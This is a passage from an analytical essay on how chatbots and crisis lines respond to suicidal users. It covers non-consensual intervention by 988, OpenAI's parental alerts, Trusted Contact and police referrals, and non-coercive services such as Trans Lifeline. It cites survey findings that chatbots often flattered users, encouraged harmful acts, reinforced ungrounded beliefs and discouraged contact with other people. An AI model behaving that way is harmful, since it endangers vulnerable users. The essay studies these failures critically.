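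Coercion may itself cause harm. Emanuel and colleagues also cite research in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later. This does not prove that feeling coerced raised the risk, because these patients may have been more unwell to begin with, which would also make coercion more likely. But it is a reason to seek the person's agreement even when they will go to hospital either way.

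The evidence supports sending help when someone has just attempted suicide or is attempting it now. It gives much less support to overriding the wishes of someone who has suicidal thoughts but has not acted on them. Most people who write to a chatbot about suicide are probably in the second group.

### The harms people describe

The most detailed criticism of 988's practice is *The Problem with 988*, by Leigh, Latty and colleagues. Trans Lifeline, an American peer-run crisis line for transgender people, published the report in 2024 and helped pay for it. Trans Lifeline does not send emergency services without consent.

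The researchers collected 210 survey responses and interviewed 26 people who had been through mental health crises. They describe non-consensual interventions that led to forced hospital stays, physical violence and lasting psychological harm. Some people also lost money, and some no longer trusted crisis lines. The report argues that the danger is greatest for Black and brown, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people, because their encounters with the police are more likely to turn violent. Even an intervention the caller initially agreed to can become coercive once officers arrive.

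The report advocates ending non-consensual intervention, suicide risk assessment and cooperation with the police. Its participants volunteered, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to do so. Their accounts show that these harms happen, but not how often, or how many other people are alive because someone sent help. The report's definition of non-consensual intervention also includes consent given under pressure and whatever responders do later, such as making an arrest, so it covers much more than the cases that 988 records as involuntary.

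Leigh and colleagues tried to get better figures by filing freedom of information requests with the federal agency in 2022 and 2023 and sending questionnaires to Vibrant and several national crisis lines, most of which did not fill them in. Vibrant's white paper has since answered some of the questions about frequency, but not those about what happened to people. Leigh and colleagues also object that 988 advertises itself as private and confidential without mentioning that emergency services may come uninvited. That objection holds even if harmful rescues are rare, because callers who don't know this can happen can't consider it when deciding what to disclose.

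### Parental alerts

Chatbot companies have also begun to alert others, and OpenAI has described its arrangements in the most detail. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), if automated systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. The parent receives only the information needed to support the teenager's safety and can't read the conversations.

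The alerts appear unreliable. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, reported tests in which researchers posing as teenagers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects, which suggests that the system relies more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

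If the system gives that much weight to a user's history, it may miss a teenager who first mentions suicide when the danger is greatest. Waiting for a pattern would reduce false alarms, which is a reasonable aim because each one could frighten a family or expose a private conversation. But parents who have linked their accounts may take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

It is hard to say whether the teenager has consented. A teenager who knows about the link and freely accepts it has agreed in advance. One who accepts because a parent insists has agreed in a much weaker sense, and may not want the parent to know anything during a crisis. In many countries parents can make medical decisions for a child, so telling them is easier to justify than telling an adult's relatives, but their consent is still not the teenager's. An alert, even one that reveals no details, could make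 the crisis worse for a teenager like the survey respondent who had not come out to a hostile family.

### Trusted Contact

For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) describes an optional form of escalation in which the user nominates one other adult, such as a friend or relative. The nominee receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can choose someone else. Either side can end the arrangement at any time.

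When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to the contact first, and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short email, text or in-app message. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on having the conversation. It includes no quotations or transcripts.

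Users opt in to Trusted Contact before a crisis, so they agree to escalation in advance. OpenAI also warns them before it alerts the contact, so they know about the alert and have a chance to agree at the time by reaching the contact first. Someone who can't bear to start the conversation may want this kind of help.

The difficult case is when the user reads the warning and objects. Advance consent is useful partly because it can still apply if the person changes their mind during a crisis, when they may be least willing to involve anyone else. But the user may also have a good reason to object, for instance if the contact has since become part of the problem. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement whether removing the contact after the warning stops the message. Users could settle the matter while they are calm if they were asked at enrolment how they would want a later objection handled.

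A user who never objects has agreed only to the message, not to what the contact does after receiving it. A frightened friend may call the police. In Allegheny County, friends and relatives made 48.8% of the referrals that led to an assessment for involuntary admission. The advice linked in the message may make such responses less likely, but users should know they could happen before choosing a contact.

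Human review makes errors less likely than using a classifier alone, which could be wrong about most of the people it flags. But it also brings another person into a private conversation, so the user needs to have agreed to the review as well as to the message. An hour is quick for alerting a friend, but it could be too slow if an attempt is under way, and OpenAI still directs users to crisis lines and emergency services. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team reviewing ChatGPT messages could not keep up. That team may not handle Trusted Contact, but its backlog is a reason to ask how often OpenAI meets its target.

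A 988 centre has to confirm that emergency responders reached the person. OpenAI describes no similar check that the contact has read the message or found the user safe. If the contact is asleep, the message may achieve nothing before morning. The feature also helps only people who have set it up, and Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported difficulty finding it.

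A simpler option would be for the chatbot to seek consent during the crisis by asking, "Shall I send Anna a message asking her to call you?" and showing the user the exact wording. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring something similar, one-click messages and calls to emergency contacts. Asking in the moment would not help someone who refuses all contact, but it avoids guessing what the user would have wanted.

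### Telling the police

Reporting a suicidal user to the police without the user's agreement would be a non-consensual intervention. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service months earlier would hardly change this, because few people see accepting them as a decision about what should happen in a crisis.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement". It said this was to respect users' privacy, because conversations with ChatGPT are so personal.

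Three weeks later, OpenAI announced a different policy for teenagers. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (16 September 2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, the company will try to contact the parents. If it can't reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities. Either step would be a non-consensual intervention unless the teenager had agreed to it.

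OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety commits the company to notifying the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to other people. For self-harm, it describes crisis resources, encouragement to seek help, and parental alerts, but it does not mention contacting the police about either adults or teenagers. A user who threatens both themselves and someone else would presumably fall under the rule on harm to others.

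On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. The post was about violence, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not break the figure down, so it is unclear whether any of the referrals concerned self-harm, or whether OpenAI still rules out such referrals for adults. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that there was no earlier figure for comparison and that regular safety reports are due to begin in early 2027. Those reports could settle this by listing self-harm referrals separately, for adults and for teenagers, even if the numbers are zero.

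Even if all 200 referrals had concerned suicide, they would be far fewer than the roughly 1.8 million people who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT each week. Calling the police about 1% of those people would mean 18,000 calls a week, more than the 16,402 involuntary responses that the centres in Vibrant's largest data set recorded in four years.

At that scale, a company could not do what 988 expects of a counsellor, which is to talk with each person, try every less invasive option and then confirm that help arrived. It would also usually have no address to give the dispatcher. If a user says that an attempt is in progress, a chatbot can still press them to call an ambulance, ask whether anyone is nearby, and offer to help them explain what has happened.

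## Approaches that rule out coercion

OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not reporting suicidal adults to the police. Some services for suicidal people go further and treat a promise not to call anyone as part of the help. Samaritans, Trans Lifeline and the Alternatives to Suicide groups are the best known, but their rules differ considerably.

### What each one promises

Samaritans volunteers listen and help callers explore their feelings, without steering them towards a decision. Samaritans' *Contact a Samaritan* says, "We won't make decisions for you, and we'll support the decisions you make." But Samaritans does have a policy of asking about suicide in every call, according to Nightline Association's *Suicide calls*.

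Samaritans lists eight exceptions to confidentiality. Several protect other people or the service, such as those for bomb warnings, threats to harm a third person and abuse of volunteers. Two matter most in a suicidal crisis. Volunteers call an ambulance if a caller seems incapable of making rational decisions, and the charity may contact other services about an identifiable child or "adult at risk". Samaritans' *What to expect when you talk to us* explains that this safeguarding policy covers everyone under 18 and some adults who can't make a decision about their own safety, for instance because they don't understand the risks or lose consciousness during the call. Volunteers can't see callers' phone numbers, so they can act only if the caller has given identifying details.

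Samaritans' *Our principles* reports that in 2023–24 volunteers raised 3,790 safeguarding concerns about callers, and the charity made 1,198 referrals to outside bodies such as the ambulance service or the police. These figures presumably include children and people in danger from someone else, and they don't show how many callers had agreed to a referral.

Samaritans' rule depends mainly on whether the caller can still decide, so an adult who understands the risk and refuses an ambulance can usually expect Samaritans to respect the refusal. CALM, another British helpline, bases its rule on what is happening instead. Under its *Helpline confidentiality policy*, staff contact the emergency services without consent when someone is carrying out a suicide plan, provided that the person has already given enough information for responders to find them.

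Trans Lifeline, whose operators are all transgender, has fewer exceptions. According to its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*, the hotline calls the authorities only if the caller asks, someone else faces a credible threat, or laws on child abuse and neglect require it. The rule makes no exception for an attempt in progress or for a caller who can't make decisions. Many of the reasons are specific to trans people. Police officers may be hostile to them, a visit can out a young caller to their family, and a history of involuntary commitment can make it harder to get gender-affirming treatment.

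Alternatives to Suicide groups usually meet weekly for about 90 minutes. Two facilitators lead each group, and both have had suicidal thoughts and may still have them. Wildflower Alliance's *Alternatives to Suicide* describes an approach in which nobody calls the police or a crisis team, and nobody gives advice or assesses a member unless that member asks. DISCHARGED, an Australian organisation that runs such groups, says members avoid "rescuing or reporting on one another".

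In an interview published by Cutler and Mazel-Carlton, the groups' director of training, Caroline Mazel-Carlton, contrasts this approach with risk assessment. A clinician asks whether the person has a plan, while a group asks why they want to die and what has kept them alive. If someone feels worthless, a facilitator might ask where that message came from, or what makes a person worthy.

The Western Mass Recovery Learning Community's *Charter for Alternatives to Suicide Mutual Support Groups* makes members responsible "to" but not "for or over" one another. Members owe each other honesty and attention but can't answer for each other's choices. Groups keep no attendance records beyond total numbers and must be open about any limits to privacy.

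### Force, judgement and neutrality

People discussing these services often merge three claims: that a helper should never use force, that they should respect the person's own judgement, and that they should be neutral about whether the person lives. Someone can accept one and reject the others. A friend might plead with a suicidal man to stay alive and disagree with everything he says about his life, yet still refuse to call the police on him.

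| | Never use force for the person's own safety | Respect the person's own judgement | Stay neutral on whether they live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans | No: makes exceptions for children and for adults who can't decide | Yes, for adults who can decide | No, though volunteers don't press callers |
| Trans Lifeline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alternatives to Suicide | Yes | Yes, including how members explain their own thoughts | Nearly |

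Samaritans' *Our mission, vision and values* lists both a vision of fewer deaths by suicide and a belief that people have the right to find their own solutions. Trans Lifeline describes saving lives as its mission, and it refuses to send the police partly because it believes this would increase its callers' risk of suicide. A developer could adopt Trans Lifeline's rule and still have a chatbot tell users plainly that it hopes they will stay alive.

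Alternatives to Suicide comes closest to neutrality. According to its charter, suicide prevention is "one outcome" of the groups, and Mazel-Carlton says the groups don't regard a member's later attempt as a failure. But they are hardly indifferent, because people in the groups also look for what would make life more livable.

### The argument from disclosure

The main practical argument for ruling out coercion can be set out in three steps:

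1. Fear of coercion stops some suicidal people from speaking.
2. Speaking to someone helps them.
3. A promise not to coerce would lead more people to speak, and this would protect more people than the promise would leave in danger.

There is good evidence that people fear coercion if they disclose suicidal thoughts. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of psychotherapy clients who had concealed such thoughts. 70% said they feared the practical consequences of telling their therapist, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were reduced.

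Other people mention their suicidal thoughts but hide how serious they are. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of such thoughts around pregnancy and birth, one participant told a therapist about the thoughts but not the intent or the plan. The threat of intervention can therefore lead people to withhold the information a helper needs to judge whether to intervene. Uncertainty about the rules can also make people less open. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was reluctant to be honest with a university counsellor because they were away from their home state and unsure of the local reporting laws.

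Trans Lifeline's own survey of about 800 trans people in 2015 is weaker evidence. Roughly 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of that group said they felt unsafe doing so in a crisis. About a quarter of all respondents reported contact with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call. That seems too high if only about 30% had ever called a hotline, unless other people made many of the calls. People who felt strongly about coercion may also have been more likely to respond.

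Fear of coercion seems to be a minor reason for choosing a chatbot. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. Of the 202, 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that nobody could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if they were admitted to hospital. But only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the system as their most important reason. Far more, 62.4%, did not want to burden or worry another person, and a promise not to call the police does little to address that concern.

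The survey also asked respondents to rank six possible replies to a message about suicidal thoughts. Those without suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked replies that gave crisis resources or connected the user to a human an average of 1.30 places above replies that continued the conversation. Among those with at least two signs of high risk, the difference was only 0.07 places. This high-risk group did not reject outside help, but it seems the least eager for escalation, even though escalation is mainly meant to protect it.

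The evidence that talking helps comes mostly from conversations with people. Talking about suicide with clinicians and researchers often reduces distress, and callers to crisis lines tend to feel better by the end of the call. Chatbots are less reliable. Varadarajan and colleagues found that users with recent suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits to other users but more harm. Overall, 54.0% of users had encountered at least one of three dangerous chatbot behaviours: encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging them from talking to other people, or reinforcing an ungrounded belief. The share was 66.7% among users with active suicidal thoughts and 44.1% among the rest. Users with such thoughts may bring up more dangerous subjects, which could explain part of the gap.

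Nobody has tested the third step directly, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose a crisis line answers 100,000 calls and, like 988, sends emergency services without consent in about 1% of them, or 1,000. If it stopped doing so, it would have to reach enough extra people to make up for any lives lost:

extra people needed = (interventions given up × share that save a life) ÷ reduction in each extra person's risk of suicide

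Suppose a crisis line has 100,000 callers, intervenes without consent for 1% of them, and lowers a caller's risk of suicide from 0.5% to 0.4% by talking. If 2% of those 1,000 interventions save a life, ending them would lead to 20 more deaths, and the line would need 20,000 extra callers to prevent as many. If 10% save a life, it would need 100,000 extra callers, double its current number in total. All these figures are invented except the 1%. The calculation leaves out the harm that interventions do and the benefit to existing callers who would speak more freely, both of which favour promising not to intervene without consent.

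The share of interventions that save a life is unknown. *Non-clinical interventions and services for individuals with suicide distress or crisis* (Petrunoff, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of Northern Ireland's Lifeline in which callers whom staff referred to emergency services had a significantly lower risk of suicide. This is striking because these callers had presumably been in greater danger than others. But staff did not choose them at random, and some may have agreed to the referral, so the result is not evidence for force itself. It does count against Mazel-Carlton's claim that acute hospitalisation "only increases suicide rates", which goes well beyond what studies of hospital care have found.

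A line could also send help without a caller's agreement only when an attempt is in progress. Among the high-risk calls in the 2012 study of eight Lifeline centres, counsellors sent help without agreement in about 121, and an attempt was already in progress in roughly 47 of those. This limit would have prevented about three in five of these interventions while keeping the ones most likely to save a life. The line could not promise never to send help without agreement, but it could tell callers that it would do so only during an attempt.

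Some clinicians already reassure people in a similar way. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, therapists who treat people connected with the US military describe telling clients in advance when they would recommend a hospital stay. They explain that suicidal thoughts alone don't necessarily lead to hospitalization, and that any such decision would not come as a surprise. This should help clients who think the rules are stricter than they are, but it will help less when clients know they are close to the threshold. No study appears to have compared this kind of explanation with an absolute promise.

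### Capacity and soft paternalism

The argument from disclosure would fail if promising not to coerce people led to more deaths, but another argument, based on decision-making capacity, would not. Capacity is the ability to understand the relevant facts, weigh them, and reach and communicate a choice. An adult who has capacity may refuse an operation even if they will die without it. In England and Wales, the law presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision does not prove that they lack it. According to this argument, if some suicidal adults also have capacity, a helper has no more right to force help on them than a surgeon has to operate on a patient who refuses.

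Mishara and Weisstub's *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas in Suicide Prevention*, written before the American Lifeline became 988, described Samaritans as respecting a caller's right to decide to die by suicide, whereas American helplines had to send help during an attempt even against the caller's will. Samaritans' present exceptions work much like a capacity test, which a volunteer has to apply based on what they hear.

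The main alternative to this view is soft paternalism, which holds that people may run their own lives, but that a helper may stop someone whose choice may not be informed or voluntary for long enough to find out whether it is. For example, if a friend hides a drunk man's phone so that he can't resign by text, the man can still resign in the morning, so the friend hasn't overruled his judgement about the job. Hard paternalism would allow the friend to stop him even when he is sober.

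A soft paternalist has many reasons to doubt that a person in a suicidal crisis is making a voluntary choice. The person may be drunk, exhausted, in severe pain or under pressure from a violent partner. They may wrongly believe that their family would be better off without them. The urge often weakens within hours, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, which suggests that few of them had a settled wish to die. Interrupting an attempt also preserves the person's chance to change their mind, which death would end.

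The survival finding does not show that survivors were glad someone stopped them, or that stopping them required force. Some had only a weak intention to die, and some later received help they wanted. The finding also does not identify the few who had a settled wish to die. But a helper who can't tell these groups apart during a crisis has a reason to prefer delay.

Opponents of coercion can reply that a capacity test is meaningless if wanting to die is enough to fail it, since no suicidal person could then pass. They can also point out that soft paternalism justifies only as much force as it takes to find out whether the person's choice is voluntary. That might cover sending an ambulance during an attempt, but several days on a locked ward would need further justification. Suicidal thoughts are also not always a brief crisis. Trans Lifeline reports that for many trans people, they are a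 manageable, long-term response to trauma.

Both positions allow a helper to send an ambulance for someone who is confused or unconscious, and both favour talking while it might still work. They conflict over an adult who sounds lucid, has begun an attempt and refuses help. Someone who relies on capacity would respect the refusal, but a soft paternalist would say that sounding lucid for a few minutes is not enough to show that a choice is free and informed.

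### The evidence on peer-run support

No controlled trial appears to have tested either Alternatives to Suicide or the effect of a promise not to coerce. The nearest thing to outcome evidence is a 2019 evaluation by DISCHARGED and Curtin University, based on interviews with members of DISCHARGED's groups in Perth. According to a summary by DISCHARGED, members felt that the facilitators accepted and understood them, and sharing their thoughts made them feel less alone. They also felt responsible to the group, and some said that thinking about how their death would affect the others had kept them going in harder times.

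Rhodanthe, Wishart and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the Alternatives to Suicide Approach*, quote a bolder conclusion from the same evaluation, that members went longer between thinking of suicide and attempting it, if they attempted it at all. Interviews can show what people value in a group, but supporting a claim about attempts requires counting them and comparing members with similar people outside the group. People who had left because the group did not suit them were also probably less likely to take part in the evaluation.

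The 2022 report, also from Curtin, describes the approach but doesn't measure outcomes. Its researchers interviewed 10 advocates, three trainers and five facilitators. Two of its four authors train facilitators and run groups, and ConnectGroups, which commissioned the work, was setting up more groups. The report's conclusion that the approach is "vitally needed" therefore mainly reflects what the approach's supporters believe.

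A broader review by Petrunoff and colleagues, which the Sax Institute produced for the New South Wales health ministry, covered non-clinical support for suicidal people in the community. They found 15 studies published since 2019, none of them a randomised trial and none about Alternatives to Suicide. They included only work published in peer-reviewed journals, which excludes reports like Curtin's. Their evidence on Samaritans was that calls lasted longer when the volunteer and caller were in different regions, which they treat as a sign that callers felt supported. They conclude that there is a "dearth of evidence" about what works, but add that this does not mean the services are ineffective.

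There is more research on peer support in general. *Peer-Led Models Focussed on Emotional Distress and Suicide Prevention* (Smith, Giugni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 papers, 37 of them about suicidal crisis or distress. Participants generally liked the programmes and reported better mood, coping and social connection, but the review concluded that the field still needs much more research.

The most rigorous trial, *Peer Support Intervention for Suicide Prevention Among High-Risk Adults in Michigan* (Pfeiffer, Abraham and colleagues, 2025), did not show that peer support reduced suicide attempts. It randomly assigned 455 patients from psychiatric wards who had had suicidal thoughts or made a recent attempt to one of two groups. Both groups received their usual care and a follow-up contact soon after discharge. For three months, one group could also meet regularly with a peer specialist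 who had been suicidal. Over six months, 14.9% of the peer group and 17.2% of the other group attempted suicide, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. Two people in the peer group and none in the other died by suicide, too few to support any conclusion.

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in attempts from 36% to 22%, and more than a third of the participants did not complete the six-month assessment. The trial also did not test what happens when helpers rule out coercion. The peers asked about suicidal thoughts at every meeting and followed a script for deciding whether to involve a clinician, which Alternatives to Suicide would not allow.

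Advocates answer that anyone who judges the groups by counting suicide attempts misunderstands their purpose. In NSUN's *Alternatives to Suicide*, the founder of a British group recalls a friend's remark that members aren't OK when they arrive and that 90 minutes won't change that. The group offers them a place to talk about wanting to die without anyone taking control. If that is the aim, members' accounts are the right evidence, and so far they are favourable.

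Advocates also see a double standard. Rhodanthe and colleagues point out that mental health services routinely use risk assessment and hospital admission despite poor evidence for either. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for peer groups. Some supporters do claim that their approach saves lives, and that claim needs the same kind of proof as it would for any other treatment. The British founder calls the group, which cost £250 to set up, a "lifesaving intervention". Trans Lifeline claims "a higher rate of success" than it would have if callers felt that it had violated their trust, but gives no figures.

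Such proof is hard to get from groups that keep no records. It would be easier to test whether promising not to use coercion affects what people disclose. A service that had adopted a non-coercive policy could describe it prominently to a randomly chosen half of its new users and only in the usual small print to the rest, then compare how many in each half mentioned a suicide plan or intent. A chatbot company could do this more easily than a crisis line, since it already has the users and the software.

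### Whether a chatbot can keep such a promise

A promise not to coerce has to cover the whole company, not just the model. It could mean that nobody will read the conversation, that nobody will pass it on, or that nobody will send help the user didn't ask for. A company that stores conversations, scans them with a classifier and has staff review some of them can't promise that nobody will read them.

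A service can review conversations without being coercive. According to Samaritans' *Privacy statement*, its staff and volunteers sometimes listen in on live calls or check web chats, under the same strict confidentiality policies as the volunteers who answer. A chatbot company could similarly let reviewers correct the classifier or improve the chatbot's replies, but bar them from contacting anyone about an adult without that adult's consent. The standard of the Alternatives to Suicide groups would be much harder to meet, because those groups leave almost nothing to review.

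A company that made the promise would still need exceptions for court orders and threats to other people. Children are a bigger problem, because a chatbot company often doesn't know how old a user is. OpenAI could not honestly make the promise to teenagers who use ChatGPT, since it may contact their parents or the authorities. For adults, OpenAI's August 2025 statement about the police described its practice but did not commit the company to keeping it.

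Samaritans' callers also don't have to rely entirely on its policy, because a volunteer who can't see their number can't easily send anyone to them. A chatbot company may have users' email addresses and payment details, so users have to trust it not to use those details to find them.

A chatbot can still be truthful about its limits by explaining that it can't call anyone itself, that staff may read the conversation, and in which cases the company would contact someone. Users seem to want this candour. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked how important seven qualities were in a chatbot's support, honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first, openness about the limits of privacy second, and emotional warmth last. Users whose chatbots had promised confidentiality, perhaps falsely, also tended to rely on them more, although the association was modest and does not show that the promise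 caused the reliance.

### Support from something that is not a peer

A chatbot can easily adopt some of the peer approach. It can ask why someone wants to die as well as whether they have a plan. It can avoid assuming that the person is ill, and give advice only when asked. It can still ask directly about suicide, as Samaritans volunteers do, and find out whether an attempt has begun.

A chatbot has never been suicidal, and it would be lying if it claimed otherwise. Members of the DISCHARGED groups valued facilitators who knew what it was like. They also mattered to one another, and for some this was a reason to stay alive. Many people choose a chatbot because they can't burden it, and one respondent told Varadarajan and colleagues that other people would expect usefulness in return for emotional support. Having no obligation to a chatbot may make it easier to speak, but it also removes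 the sense of being needed that some group members got from one another.

Deferring to someone's own account of their life is also riskier for a chatbot than for a group, because a chatbot may just agree, while group members can respond with their own experience, which may differ. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 73.8% of users had encountered sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), and no other chatbot behaviour had a stronger association with bad outcomes. A chatbot can respect a user's right to decide without endorsing every belief behind the decision.

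Samaritans is therefore a closer model for a chatbot than a peer group is, because its volunteers need not have been suicidal themselves. But human contact is one of Samaritans' core values, and a chatbot can offer that only by helping the user find a person to talk to. Varadarajan and colleagues found that users whose chatbots suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted, while suggesting professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting anyone. The chatbots may have suggested friends, relatives or peers mostly to users who already had someone to call. A chatbot could tell users who have no one to call that some Alternatives to Suicide groups meet online, and let them decide whether to join.

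## Five cases in which the approaches conflict

With most users, a chatbot can follow several of the four approaches at once. A safety plan already lists professionals and crisis lines, for example, so planning doesn't conflict with referral. Two approaches conflict when following one makes the other impossible. For instance, a company can't promise confidentiality and also keep the option of alerting somebody. The five users below are invented, and each asks for something that is hard to provide under at least one approach.

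### An adult who will not call a crisis line again

A woman has had suicidal thoughts on and off for years. Tonight they are no worse than usual, but she wants to talk about them. The last time she called a crisis line, police came to her home, and she tells the chatbot she will never call one again.

Someone trained in safety planning would ask what happened that night and help her write a plan she is willing to use. Its fifth step could name her doctor or therapist instead of a crisis line. The plan could also record who she would want to come if she were in immediate danger. In the United States, she could also make a psychiatric advance directive, which 988 Lifeline compares to a living will. Its legal force varies by state.

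A helper who relies on referral would look for a service with different rules. Stand with Trans' *Trans Lifeline Library* sorts crisis lines by whether they contact emergency services without the caller's permission. A plus sign marks those that never do, and an asterisk marks those that make exceptions when a minor or another person is in danger. A similar list for the general public would help a chatbot refer users like her.

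Even a supporter of non-consensual intervention would not call anyone tonight, because recurring thoughts without present intent fall short of imminent risk. The disagreement starts when she asks what would happen if the thoughts got worse. Trans Lifeline says its callers often ask whether the operator will call someone if they say how they feel. It says its answer is generally no, but a 988 counsellor can't honestly give that answer.

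The two services disagree less than this suggests about how a police visit could harm her. 988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) acknowledges that involuntary intervention can cause trauma and shame, leave people with hospital bills and deter them from seeking help again. 988 Lifeline requires its counsellors to learn about these harms, but keeps the option because it believes force sometimes saves a life. Trans Lifeline believes that for its callers the threat of force adds to the danger.

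Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers almost exactly this kind of user. Under these instructions, Claude should acknowledge a bad experience with crisis services without dwelling on the details, and still offer resources. It should not agree that avoiding all future help is the sensible conclusion. It also should not make categorical claims about whether a helpline will keep a call confidential or involve the authorities, because this varies.

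Each instruction is sensible, but together they may leave her with very little help. Her fear has some basis, since 988 centres send emergency services without the caller's agreement in about a quarter of the calls they judge to involve imminent risk. If Claude suggests a helpline but won't discuss when that helpline calls the police, she has no new reason to try it. Claude could probably stay within the instructions by linking to the helpline's published policy and pointing out its exceptions.

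Two pieces of expert advice can also conflict in her case. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside and other specialists had written to chatbot companies, urging them to avoid "carceral responses" (those that involve police or detention) and to direct users consistently to trusted people and to crisis lines such as 988. But 988 can send the police, so a trusted person is the better suggestion for this woman.

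The answer would change if the woman were at greater risk tonight than on other nights. Whiteside thinks a chatbot should find out whether someone is planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go, and should steer people more firmly towards human contact the more distressed they are. If the woman said she meant to act tonight and refused every step to make herself safer, a 988 counsellor would have to send help, but a Trans Lifeline operator still would not.

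### An adult who forbids a call during an attempt

A man writes that he has begun a suicide attempt and insists that nobody call for help. It is too late to write a safety plan, so safety planning and referral would both have the AI urge him to call an ambulance, ask whether anyone is close enough to help, and keep talking with him until someone arrives. A non-coercive helper can do the same, although an Alternatives to Suicide group would normally give advice only if he asked for it.

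The main conflict is over what to do if he still refuses. 988 Lifeline requires its counsellors to request emergency services even without his consent, which Trans Lifeline forbids.

British helplines mostly fall between these positions. Momtazian and McCarthy (2024) consulted established helplines, including Samaritans, CALM and Childline, for *Suicide Calls Guidance*, their advice to Nightlines, the listening services that students run at universities. All the helplines they consulted would offer to call emergency services during an attempt. They would also sometimes call against the caller's wishes, usually when the caller has taken steps to end their life, the helpline knows the location, and the caller is incoherent or unconscious.

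Nightline volunteers must not judge whether a caller has the capacity to decide, because even health professionals find this difficult. Momtazian and McCarthy recommend treating a caller who gives a specific location as having implicitly consented to help. The argument for implied consent is weak when the man has just forbidden a call, since he may have mentioned his street for some other reason. It is stronger if the helpline explained its rule when he first mentioned suicide, as some helplines do, because he then gave his location knowing what might follow. It doesn't work for a company that finds his address in its billing records.

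988 Lifeline gives three reasons for overriding a refusal. People usually remain ambivalent about dying until the end, and calling a suicide prevention service is a sign of that ambivalence. Distress can also narrow their thinking until they can't consider other ways to relieve their pain, and psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgement further. Distress and impaired judgement are equally relevant when someone is typing to a chatbot. The argument from ambivalence is less convincing there, because people also use ChatGPT for recipes and tax questions, and opening it does not imply a wish for rescue. But telling anyone about an attempt already under way may well imply one.

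The two sides disagree about whether a refusal in the middle of an attempt reflects a settled decision. Momtazian and McCarthy cite interviews with people who survived attempts, two-thirds of whom had considered the attempt for less than an hour. Survivors may have been less determined than those who died, but the finding still supports Momtazian and McCarthy's advice to offer help more than once during a call. A chatbot should do the same, because the man may accept an ambulance ten minutes after refusing one.

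Services that call for help without a person's consent generally think they should tell the person. Self Injury Support, a British charity, calls 999 if it knows who and where someone is and thinks they are at risk of significant harm or death, and it always tells them. *FOI248 Response Document 8 Desk Aide*, written for British government staff who take calls from the public, advises that staff don't need the caller's consent but should explain what is happening and why. The man might leave or stop replying when he is told. But deceiving him would confirm what many people fear about asking for help, and he might never ask again.

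The most important fact a chatbot company lacks is his location, because without it the company can only try to persuade him to call or to let someone in. If the company knows where he is, the next question is whether he can still decide for himself, the test Samaritans would apply.

What he means by having begun also matters. The 988 Lifeline recognises that someone who has taken a step towards suicide may still be able to return to safety without an ambulance, and its counsellors must try for this first. If he may already be injured, the chatbot should treat it as a medical emergency and not try to judge from his messages how serious the injury is.

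### A 15-year-old who wants it kept secret

A 15-year-old girl writes that she has been thinking about suicide. She will say more only if the chatbot promises to tell nobody.

Services that respect an adult's refusal of help disagree about whether to make an exception for a child. Samaritans' staff and volunteers raise a concern when they have reasonable grounds to think an identifiable child is at risk of serious harm, though they also consider the child's wishes (Watts, 2023, *Learn about our Safeguarding Policy*). Trans Lifeline makes no exception for a caller's age alone.

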